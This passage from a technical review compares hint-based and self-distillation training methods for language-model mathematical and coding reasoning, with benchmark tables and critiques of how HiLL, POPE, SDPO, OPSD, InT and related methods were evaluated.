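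These differences are small enough that the details of the experiment matter. Xia and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps over 500 steps of training and reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark accuracy. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints on the same benchmarks used for the final result makes scores somewhat higher than they would be on fresh problems. Both versions of HiLL had this advantage, so it doesn't obviously favour the transfer weight, but a gap of 0.9 points could come partly from luck in the selection. The paper's table gives no error margins.

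HiLL also used more computing. Each training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on the Llama model and 2.6 times as long on the Qwen model. Xia and colleagues think the extra time is justified because HiLL learns from problems that GRPO wastes. But they did not give GRPO the same amount of computing, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the hints.

The results for Scaf-GRPO show why all such comparisons call for caution. Zhang and colleagues found that Scaf-GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's average from 26.1% to 28.8%. In the SAGE experiments, the source of the figures for older methods in the table above, it did slightly worse than GRPO on the same model. The two groups used different training problems and partly different benchmarks, which was enough to reverse the result.

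Xia and colleagues have better evidence that the transfer weight worked as intended during training. Hint reliance stayed low with the weight but rose steadily without it. With the weight, the hinter also wrote shorter hints with fewer mathematical expressions. They tried three strengths of the reliance penalty, and all three led to better scores than no penalty.

### A hint that gave away the answer

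Xia and colleagues describe HiLL's hints as conceptual, but one of their own examples does not fit that description. The problem concerns a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and asks for the length of the shorter diagonal. The usual method is to draw a line from one end of the shorter parallel side, parallel to the side of length 10. This cuts off a triangle with sides 14, 10 and 33 − 21 = 12. In that triangle, the cosine of the angle between the sides of 14 and 12 is

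(14² + 12² − 10²) / (2 · 14 · 12) = 5/7.

The square of the diagonal is 33² + 14² − 2 · 33 · 14 · 5/7 = 625, so the diagonal is 25.

The hint from HiLL mentions a triangle involving 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25". The 12 is the one length that the solver has to work out, and "just above 25" nearly gives the answer, though it is slightly wrong. The hinter's instructions forbid it to reveal the answer or any specific numerical value. The version of HiLL without the transfer weight wrote a much longer hint, which explained how to draw the line and which theorem to use. That hint gave away more of the solution, but a student could learn a method from it.

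The transfer weight may be poor at detecting hints like this one. Suppose a hint raises the probability of the single token "25" from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else in a 900-token attempt. The total reliance is log 90, or 4.5, but the average is only 0.005 per token, and the transfer weight is 0.98. A hint that teaches a method could change the probabilities of many tokens and get a lower weight. The reasoner succeeded in only one of eight attempts with the trapezoid hint, so it wasn't simply copying the number. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a short hint with few equations isn't necessarily conceptual.

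### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues trained a model with hints that were not designed to be conceptual, and it improved even when working without hints. Their method, POPE, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and tells it to continue from there. For each hard problem, they choose the shortest opening with which the model succeeds at least once before training. The model then trains on an equal mixture of these problems with and without the opening.

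Qu and colleagues explain the benefit with an idea they call stitching. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model almost never finds the first two. If it starts from step 3, it can practise the other eight and learn to finish reliably. When it later works without the hint, it only has to find the first two steps by chance once, because it has already learned to finish from there. That attempt earns a reward, so GRPO can reinforce the first two steps as well.

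Models that write long reasoning traces also tend to revisit earlier steps. When such a model restates or checks the part of the solution it was given, it is trained to move between the original problem and the later steps, which should make those steps easier to reach without the hint.

Qu and colleagues tested this by instead instructing the model to use the partial solution without repeating or referring to any of it. Compared with the original instruction, this led the model to solve more problems with the hint but fewer without it. The solutions it wrote without the hint also no longer resembled those it had written with it.

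The next table gives the success rates of Qwen3-4B-Instruct without hints. The model trained on the hard problems, but not on problems from AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions.

| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
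| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints raised its success rate on them by just two points, but it solved 42.5% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% when trained without hints. Hints made the largest difference after Qu and colleagues added easy problems, which nearly eliminated progress on the hard ones when the model trained without hints. On new problems, hints in training on this larger mixture raised scores by 3.4 points on HMMT and by almost nothing on AIME.

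How the model used the human solutions mattered more than whether it had them. When Qu and colleagues trained it to imitate the full solutions with supervised fine-tuning, its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%.

### Training only on problems with a head start

POPE also trains on every problem without its hint, so some of the unaided improvement could come from that half of the training. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in one set of experiments in *Reuse your FLOPs* by training a model only on problems with a partial solution. The model still got better at the original problems, without a partial solution, an effect they call back-generalization. Its success rate rose first on problems with partial solutions about as long as those in training, then on problems with shorter ones, and finally on problems with none. When the model trained only on problems with very long partial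 solutions, its unaided success rate took much longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 steps.

The model learned more than the beginnings it had seen. On one problem, many of the partial solutions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its hinted attempts. During training it used that theorem less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its attempts. Its unaided attempts changed in the same way. Setlur and colleagues conclude that stitching can't be the whole explanation, and that training changes internal representations that the model uses with or without the hint. They tracked strategies by keyword search on only two problems, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

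In another small experiment, the model practised one problem with a different problem and its full solution in the prompt. When the two problems needed the same strategy, the model learned to solve both without help. Given four attempts, it succeeded on the practised problem 63% of the time and on the example 60% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the practised problem reached only 18%. An unrelated example gave no such benefit.

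Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding partial solutions doesn't change the goal of training. If the solutions are correct and some version of the model could produce all of them, then any model that does as well as possible on the mixture of hinted and original problems also does as well as possible on the original problems. But this applies to a perfectly trained model, and real models fall well short of that. The theorem also requires the original problems to be in the mixture, so it doesn't explain back-generalization, as they acknowledge.

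For their main results, they trained on such a mixture, with three partial solutions for every original problem. They got the solutions by sampling from the untrained model until it solved each problem. Setlur and colleagues included the large amount of computing this took in their comparison with other methods, which makes the result more convincing than HiLL's. On the training problems without hints, the method beat the strongest alternative by 45 percentage points with a Llama model and 30 with a Qwen model. It also raised the Llama model's score on AIME 2025 from 38.2% to 61.3%. Amrith Setlur is a lead author of both this work and POPE, so the two aren't fully independent.

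### More reward in training, lower scores at test

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also used partial solutions to train Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematical reasoning. The prompt included the first half of each solution at first, and later only the first quarter. The model's average score on five benchmarks, tested without hints, rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. When the prompt included half of each solution throughout training, the score still reached 60.3%.

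Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, got the opposite result when they tried QuestA on problems in several languages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with part of a translated reasoning trace in its prompt and compared it with the same model trained by ordinary GRPO. The model trained with hints earned more reward during training but got fewer answers right when tested without them. Its responses also became longer and much more repetitive. Fan and colleagues conclude that it had come to rely on the hints and struggled to solve problems without them.

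Part of the reversal could also come from a difference between the training reward and the test. The reward required a correct answer, the correct format and a response entirely in the language of the question, while the test accepted a correct answer in any language. In the main experiments, ordinary GRPO led this model to drift into English, and only 3.3% of its responses on the same benchmark were both correct and in the right language. A model that reasons in English could therefore score badly on the reward and well on the test, while one whose hints keep it in Thai or Arabic could do the reverse.

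Language does not obviously explain the repetition, though, and a second result from Fan and colleagues avoids the problem. When they kept the full hints throughout training instead of gradually removing them, the model did worse on a test that required both a correct answer and the right language. Testing the QuestA model with and without hints would show dependence more directly.

If the hints did cause dependence here, the result may differ from Li and colleagues' because the models differ. Nemotron-1.5B already wrote long reasoning traces, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model. According to Qu and colleagues, a model carries over what it practised with a hint partly by going back over earlier steps, so a model that seldom does this would have more trouble carrying it over. They note that earlier work with such models had to keep adjusting the length of the partial solution,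 but POPE did not.

### How far the improvement reaches

Even when a model keeps what it learned with hints, it may be able to apply it to fewer kinds of problem. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with two versions that add either pseudocode or the name of the key algorithm to a programming problem. It compares the models when they have learned their training problems about equally well. The models trained with hints reached that point with less training and did about as well on close variants of those problems, but they did worse on more distant ones. The shorter training may have given them less opportunity to learn anything general, and continuing to train them on other problems might close the gap.

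*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) used a hint that contained the setup of the problem and appeared less and less often over training. The model used the hint well, and the share of setup claims it stated rose from 55% to 92%. The hint also led to successes on 59 problems that the model had otherwise been failing. On these problems, the model established 62 of 68 contested claims in correct attempts with the hint, but 12 of 57 in attempts without it late in training. The hints made no measurable difference on problems outside the model's training.

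## Training a model toward its own hinted predictions

Self-distillation, the kind of training Cursor used, moves a model (the student) toward the predictions of a copy of itself that sees a hint (the teacher). The student can't copy from the hint because it writes each attempt without one, but it can learn to write as if it had seen one. After such training on varied mathematics problems, models have usually written less, expressed less doubt and solved fewer new problems. The same method has worked well on narrower sets of questions, such as chemistry exercises of a few recurring types.

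### One token, step by step

At each position t in the student's attempt, let S_t be the student's probabilities for the next token, given the problem and the text so far. Let T_t be the teacher's probabilities, given the same problem and text plus the hint. Self-distillation minimises

L = Σ D(T_t, S_t),

where the sum runs over all positions and D is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. Training treats the teacher's side as fixed. Otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the hint.

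In the earlier invented example, the student is about to name a tool. It gives 60% probability to the missing tool, 30% to the right one and 10% to everything else, and it writes the missing tool's name. The teacher then processes the same text with the reminder in its prompt. It generates no text, but its probabilities at this position are 5%, 85% and 10%. With forward KL, KL(T‖S), the update to each token's underlying score is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is −0.55 for the missing tool, +0.55 for the right one and 0 for the rest. Where the reminder makes no difference, the two sets of probabilities agree and almost nothing changes.

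Each token therefore gets its own correction, and a group of attempts that all fail can still produce an update. In one common version, a token's credit is its log probability with the hint minus its log probability without it. Summing this credit over an attempt gives the same formula as hint reliance. HiLL penalises high reliance, whereas self-distillation makes the student more likely to write the tokens the hint favours.

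### SDPO and feedback from failed attempts

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced SDPO, in which the hint is feedback on the student's attempt. This feedback may be an error message from a program or another, successful attempt at the same problem. In one example, they asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then gave it the feedback "Don't include n." When the model reread its own code with this feedback in the prompt, it assigned lower probabilities only to the few tokens where the mistake was, even though it had not seen any corrected code.

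On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. It also averaged 70.2% in science and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO. The largest gain was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct rose from 22.8% to 80.0%, while the better of two GRPO versions reached 57.5%. Answers were up to 11 times shorter than with GRPO, which Hübotter and colleagues took as a sign that good reasoning doesn't have to be long.

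Training on the programming benchmark used every problem with half of that problem's test cases removed, and the final test used the same problems with all their test cases, so the result doesn't show that the model could solve new problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. SDPO's gains on the training problems were large and mostly extended to hidden test cases. On the held-out problems, SDPO lowered the scores of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. Run B in the invented example has the same pattern.

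### OPSD and reference solutions

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPSD for mathematics. The teacher's prompt contains a full reference solution as the hint, with an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. The student makes one attempt per problem, cut off at 1,024 tokens, whereas the paper's GRPO runs used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The table gives average unaided scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

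| Model | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD scores higher than GRPO at every model size when each method is judged by its best checkpoint. After 100 steps, though, OPSD scores lower than GRPO's best checkpoint on the two larger models, so its advantage is clear only on the smallest.

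Besides seeing the hint, the teacher also used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long reasoning trace before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned this mode off for the student. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the hint and the teacher's thinking mode separately. Tested with thinking off, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% before training, 33.1% after training with a thinking teacher that saw the solution, 19.5% with a non-thinking teacher that saw it, and 44.6% with a thinking teacher that didn't. The student had learned to write long reasoning traces with thinking mode off. When tested with thinking on, every version gained only about two points.

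OPSD's loss function makes its results even harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that connecting words and other stylistic tokens produced larger divergences than mathematical tokens, so they capped how much any one token could contribute to the loss. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cap can reverse the direction of training. A token that the teacher considers more likely than the student does contributes positively to the KL divergence. Once that contribution exceeds the cap, raising the student's probability for the token no longer reduces the loss. The cap doesn't affect the negative contributions from tokens that the teacher considers less likely than the student does, so raising the student's probabilities for those tokens still reduces the loss.

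In the tool example, the cap applies to the right tool. He and colleagues' formula then sets the update's new target at 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% for the right tool, 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 56% for the missing tool, and 18.5% for everything else. The right tool started at 30%, so the capped update makes it less likely, and the divergence from the teacher grows from 0.76 to 0.84.

He and colleagues observed both effects in training, with thinking mode off for student and teacher. Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved toward its teacher, its average response shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the cap, all three models moved away from the teacher, wrote longer responses and did better. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and a version that deliberately reversed the update did better still. Adhinarta and colleagues got no such improvement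 from OPSD with a non-thinking teacher on the same model and benchmark, so the size of the effect must depend on details of the training. Either way, OPSD's published gains are poor evidence that a student benefits from matching a teacher that knows the solution.

### What a student can learn from a hint it never sees

In their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) trace the idea to a theory of learning with privileged information that Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist published in 2009. In that theory, the extra information helps identify which training examples are difficult, but the learner doesn't use it to make its final decision. Self-distillation goes further by training the student to reproduce predictions that depend on the extra information.

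Suppose that several hints are compatible with what the student can see at some point in its attempt. Hint h comes up with probability w_h, and the teacher then predicts T_h. The student doesn't know which hint the teacher has, so it has to make the same prediction, S, in every case. Let A be the average of the teacher's predictions, Σ w_h T_h. The student's average loss under forward KL can then be split in two:

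Σ w_h KL(T_h‖S) = KL(A‖S) + Σ w_h KL(T_h‖A).

The last term doesn't contain S, so changing the student can't reduce it. The other term is zero only when S = A, so the student's best prediction is the average of the teacher's predictions under all the hints the teacher might have received.

If the prompt already lists the available tools, every truthful reminder must give the same list. All the T_h are then the same, the last term is zero, and the student can match the teacher exactly by learning to use the list in the prompt. This is the favourable case for a reminder like the one Cursor describes for Composer 2.5.

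The average can be harmful when the student can't infer the hint. In another invented example, a solution can continue along either of two branches, which are equally likely to be right. The hint identifies the right branch, so the teacher gives it a probability of 95%, the wrong branch 4% and the word "check" 1%. Averaged over the two possible hints, the probabilities are 49.5% for each branch and 1% for "check".

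Suppose that before training, the student gave 30% to each branch and 40% to "check", and that checking always reveals the right branch. It succeeded 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 = 70% of the time. After training, it succeeds 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 50.5% of the time. By the measure used in training, the student has improved, because its divergence from the teacher has fallen from 0.98 to 0.52. But it now picks a branch almost every time without checking, as the teacher does, and it lacks the information that justified the teacher's confidence. Reverse KL, which swaps teacher and student, leads to a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. The result here is similar, with 48.75% for each branch and 2.5% for "check".

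Even in mathematics, where the problem determines the right answer, the student can't always work out the hint, because it must choose its next token before it has done the work that would reveal the answer. If it can't yet tell which of two branches a problem needs, its prediction will be an average over both kinds of problem. A student that sees the same few problems many times can avoid this by memorising which branch each one needs, but that won't help it with new problems.

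Robotics researchers had already encountered this difficulty. Robert and Qader describe a successful case, *Learning by Cheating*, in which a driving program that knew the exact layout of the scene taught another that had only a camera. The camera image contained most of what the teacher knew, so the student could learn to recover it. Luca Weihs and colleagues studied cases in which the student can't recover the teacher's information. They showed that imitation then averages out that information and can produce provably poor behaviour, which they called the imitation gap. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time.

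The calculation describes a student that has fully minimised its loss, but real training stops well before that. Adhinarta and colleagues instead measured the direction of the very first updates. They compared each method's update with the one that would most increase reward on held-out problems, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction). On programming problems with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 0.12 and SDPO −0.17. In mathematics, every version of OPSD they tested on Qwen3 models scored below zero. The self-distillation updates were also far more consistent from one run to the next than GRPO's, though they pointed slightly the wrong way. But the measure doesn't reliably predict how a whole run will turn out. SDPO had a slightly positive score of 0.06 on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the model that lost 9.9 points on new problems.

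### How hints change what a model writes

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested whether hints make a model stop checking. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model that writes long reasoning traces, and 100 problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They gave the model different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten uncertainty words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

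| Hint in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

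When given the full solution, the model wrote about a seventh as much and used a third as many uncertainty words per token. Giving it the solution without the reasoning trace changed its writing much less, even though this more than doubled accuracy.

Kim and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of the model on 800 correct responses each. One copy trained on responses written without a hint, and the other trained on responses written with the full solution.

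| Unaided test | Before training | Trained on unhinted responses | Trained on hinted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every response in both sets reached the right answer, so checking only the answers would not have revealed a difference between them. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressed uncertainty. But the hinted responses were also much shorter, averaging about 2,000 tokens compared with about 12,000 for the unhinted ones. They may have left out calculations and failed approaches that the model needs when it works without hints. Separating these explanations would require hinted and unhinted responses of equal length, or long responses with the expressions of doubt removed.

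### Self-distillation on 14,000 mathematics problems

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used SDPO itself, in which the student writes the attempts and the teacher sees a correct solution. They trained on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 41% of its original score under SDPO, while GRPO raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B lost 12% of its score and Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. Removing the reasoning trace from the solution shown to the teacher reduced the harm, but the two larger models still ended below their starting scores.

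Qwen3-8B with thinking off was a partial exception. SDPO raised its score on AMC 2023, an easier competition, from 67% to 73% while making its responses about half as long, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%. GRPO improved the AMC score much more, though with much longer responses.

One of Kim and colleagues' examples shows the kind of error that can follow. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three read down add up to 99. The first condition means that the two digits in each column must add up to 9. The second then requires the three digits in the top row to add up to 8, which leaves 45 possibilities. After SDPO, the DeepSeek model derived both conditions, but then counted ten choices for each column and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It tested its result only on the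 example in the problem, which satisfies both conditions and so couldn't reveal the mistake. The model trained with GRPO kept the condition on the top row, went back over its work several times and got 45. Kim and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

To test whether losing the uncertainty words was itself harmful, they ran GRPO with a penalty. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, that token's advantage became −0.5 or lower, even if the attempt was correct. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than with SDPO. This is better evidence of a causal link than the fine-tuning comparison, because no hint was involved, but it is not conclusive. The baseline was ordinary GRPO, not a run that penalised ten equally common words of another kind, and discouraging "wait" also discourages the rechecking that usually follows it.

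When Kim and colleagues let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, the damage was worse than with a fixed teacher. They suggest a feedback loop in which a more confident student makes the teacher more confident. They also asked the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible. Given the solution, the model used 31.4 uncertainty words per response with this instruction and 8.8 without it, both far below the 182.5 it used without a hint. Training with this teacher reduced the loss in accuracy only slightly.

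### Why the same method helped in chemistry

The chemistry set contains 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight. Hübotter and colleagues trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest, so the test consisted of new questions of the same types. The averaging result suggests why a hint would transfer in this case. Once a model recognises a molecular weight question, it can work out most of the method it would otherwise get from a solution, and it has less need to explore alternatives.

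Kim and colleagues tested the role of variety by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO, the self-distillation method, quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO even in training. On new problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, attempted without hints, SDPO lowered scores most when the training set was smallest, and even training on the full set of 14,000 left the model below its original score. With GRPO, both scores on new problems and the use of uncertainty words rose as the training set grew. Larger samples from the same collection are also more varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from variety and how much from the number of problems.

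The success in chemistry also had a drawback that didn't show up on the chemistry test. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry alone, then tested it on chemistry and four other subjects.

| Test subject | Before training | After SDPO on chemistry | After GRPO on chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% |
| Biology | 30.5% | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 36.0% | 62.3% |
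| Physics | 59.2% | 46.6% | 60.3% |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 30.6% | 59.1% |

The tool-use score after SDPO varied widely between runs, but the general pattern held for the other sciences. SDPO training on any of the four sciences lowered the average score in the remaining subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. When the model was trained on tool use instead, SDPO improved the other subjects by about a point. SDPO training in chemistry was still a good choice for a model that will only answer questions of a few known types.

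### Models that write long reasoning traces

Training a model toward its own hinted predictions is riskiest for models that already reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with full solutions as hints. All five scored lower on average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8% and Qwen3-8B from 63.5% to 57.8%, while OLMo-7B-Think lost less than a percentage point.

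The loss appeared only when the models were allowed long responses. When responses were limited to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they did as well as the originals or worse. A developer who tested only short responses could mistake this damage for greater efficiency.

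Training attempts were cut off at 4,096 tokens, and that limit alone might have taught the models to write less. To check, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B toward the predictions of the larger Qwen3-8B, with the same limit. The student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher had no hint, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher saw the solution. The limit can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both runs.

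They then looked for positions where several continuations were plausible, defined as those where the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 25%. Showing the teacher the full solution reduced the median share of such positions in a thinking model's attempts from about 8.3% to 3.5%, but made almost no difference for a model without a thinking mode. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student began a correction with the word "but", and the hinted teacher gave that word a probability hundreds of thousands of times lower than the student did.

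After training, however, the wording changed only modestly. Verification words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, backtracking words from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. The responses expressed less doubt mostly because they were shorter. Kaur and colleagues say that their measurements don't establish what caused the drop in accuracy, and these small changes make it hard to attribute the whole drop to missing uncertainty words.

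### Attempts to limit the damage

Kaur and colleagues found two ways to avoid most of the harm. Showing the teacher only the final answer kept the student much closer to its original performance than showing the full solution did. This partly conflicts with Robert and Qader's tentative ranking of hints, which puts the bare answer among the riskiest because a student can't reconstruct it. A bare answer may do less harm because it changes the teacher's predictions less. Switching thinking mode off during training also protected Qwen3-4B, but the training didn't improve its performance on these tests. With thinking on, the model scored 59.1% before training and 59.0% after.

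Other researchers have tried to remove the part of the teacher's prediction that a student couldn't reproduce. Robert and Qader review several of these methods:

- AR-OPD starts from a teacher that sees only the first half of the solution and adds 60% of the difference between its predictions and those of a teacher that sees everything. Cases in which the student used a shortcut from the hint fell by more than 20%.
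- Purified OPSD gives another copy of the model the answer without the problem. Whatever that copy predicts must come from the answer and not from reasoning about the problem, so the method subtracts it. The student's use of uncertainty words then stayed stable.
- DemoPSD follows the teacher where its predictions are close to the student's and ignores it where they are far apart. It did better than both GRPO and SDPO.
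- ATESD adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees as the student progresses. This added between 0.95 and 2.33 points on Qwen3 models.

A drawback of DemoPSD's rule is that the teacher and student may disagree strongly either because the teacher is relying on the answer or because the student has made a serious mistake.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) takes the hint from the model's own correct attempts. The method, SSOPD, keeps ordinary GRPO and adds self-distillation only when a group of attempts contains both successes and failures. The teacher sees the shortest correct attempt, and training corrects the opening of the longest failed one. Because the model wrote the hint without help, the hint should be closer to what the student could produce alone than someone else's reference solution would be.

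SSOPD outperformed GRPO in all nine combinations of three Qwen3 models and three competitions. On Qwen3-8B it averaged 65.6%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO and 64.8% for OPSD. OPSD remained better overall on the smaller models. The GRPO and OPSD averages are identical to the best-checkpoint averages that Zhao and colleagues published earlier, so Tan and Hong may have reused them instead of repeating the runs. Each competition has only 30 problems, and Robert and Qader warn that a three-point gain from a single run on such a test is usually noise. SSOPD's 1.6-point lead over GRPO is promising mainly because SSOPD scored higher in all nine comparisons. SSOPD always uses the shortest successful attempt as its hint, which could favour brief, confident reasoning over the checking that harder problems need.

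## Rewriting a failed reasoning trace at the point of error

A trainer can also correct the reasoning trace itself. Usually, the trainer cuts a failed trace after its last sound step, writes a better next step, lets the solution continue from there, and then fine-tunes a model on the repaired text. In mathematics, this has raised unaided scores by a few points more than fine-tuning on unrepaired traces or reinforcement learning alone. But most repaired traces leave out the mistake, and a model may need to see mistakes in training to learn to recover from them.

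### What perfect examples leave out

Researchers who train programs to copy an expert's actions encountered this problem long before it arose in language models. If the expert never gets into trouble, recordings of the expert don't show how to get out of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how errors then multiply. If a program has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while it stays on the expert's path, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because one mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more.

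In their remedy, DAgger, the program acts and the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches. The program then trains again with these answers added to its data. In a racing game, a program trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it was given. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, it never fell off.

### Replacing the first wrong step

Yang and colleagues do something similar in mathematics without a human expert. Their method, InT, shows a model its own failed attempt beside a reference solution. The model checks the attempt step by step, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement, usually under 200 tokens long. A model can often do this for a problem it can't solve, because comparing an attempt with a solution is easier than finding one. Yang and colleagues discard the few corrections that contain the final answer.

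Before training on the corrections, the researchers checked whether the corrections helped. They took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts and had the model make 32 more attempts from each of several starting points.

| Text the model continued from | Problems solved at least once, of 334 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10% |
| Problem and sound steps | 31 | 0.07% |
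| Problem, sound steps and the mistake | 29 | 0.07% |
| Problem, sound steps and a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Problem, sound steps and a correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

Deleting the mistake made almost no difference by itself. The model also needed a correction to replace it, and it wrote much better corrections when it could see the reference solution. Even then, more than 98% of the attempts failed. When a larger model wrote the corrections, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 101 of the problems.

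### How much of the repaired trace to train on

A repaired trace consists of the sound steps, the correction and the rest of the solution. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on different combinations of these parts and tested each version on 235 problems.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Problems solved at least once, of 235 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps and correction | 202 | 7.71% |
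| The same, including corrections that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| Correction only | 162 | 2.87% |
| Sound steps, correction and rest of the solution | 111 | 2.31% |

They suggest that training on the sound steps helps because a correction is useful only if the model reaches the step where it applies. If fine-tuning changes how the model begins a problem, the model may make different mistakes and never reach that step.

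More surprisingly, adding the rest of a correct solution nearly halved the number of problems solved. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that copying one ending makes the model explore fewer alternatives. That fits this drop, but it doesn't obviously explain why the average success rate also fell by more than two thirds.

### InT's results on new problems

InT's final version fine-tunes the model on the sound steps and the correction, using 1,076 hard problems, then applies ordinary GRPO. The table compares it with other ways of preparing the same model for GRPO. In self-reflection, the model rewrites its whole failed solution while it can see the reference. The figures for AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist are the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

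| Training | Training problems | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% |
| GRPO only | 13.5% | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 19.1% | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% |
| Self-reflection, then GRPO | 23.2% | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| InT, then GRPO | 28.8% | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% |

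InT beats GRPO alone by about 15 percentage points on the training problems but by an average of only 3 on the four tests. Yang and colleagues' average shows a gap of 5.5 points because it includes the training problems. They also highlight a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone gained almost 12. The remaining 2.2 points equal less than one of the 40 problems they used from that benchmark.

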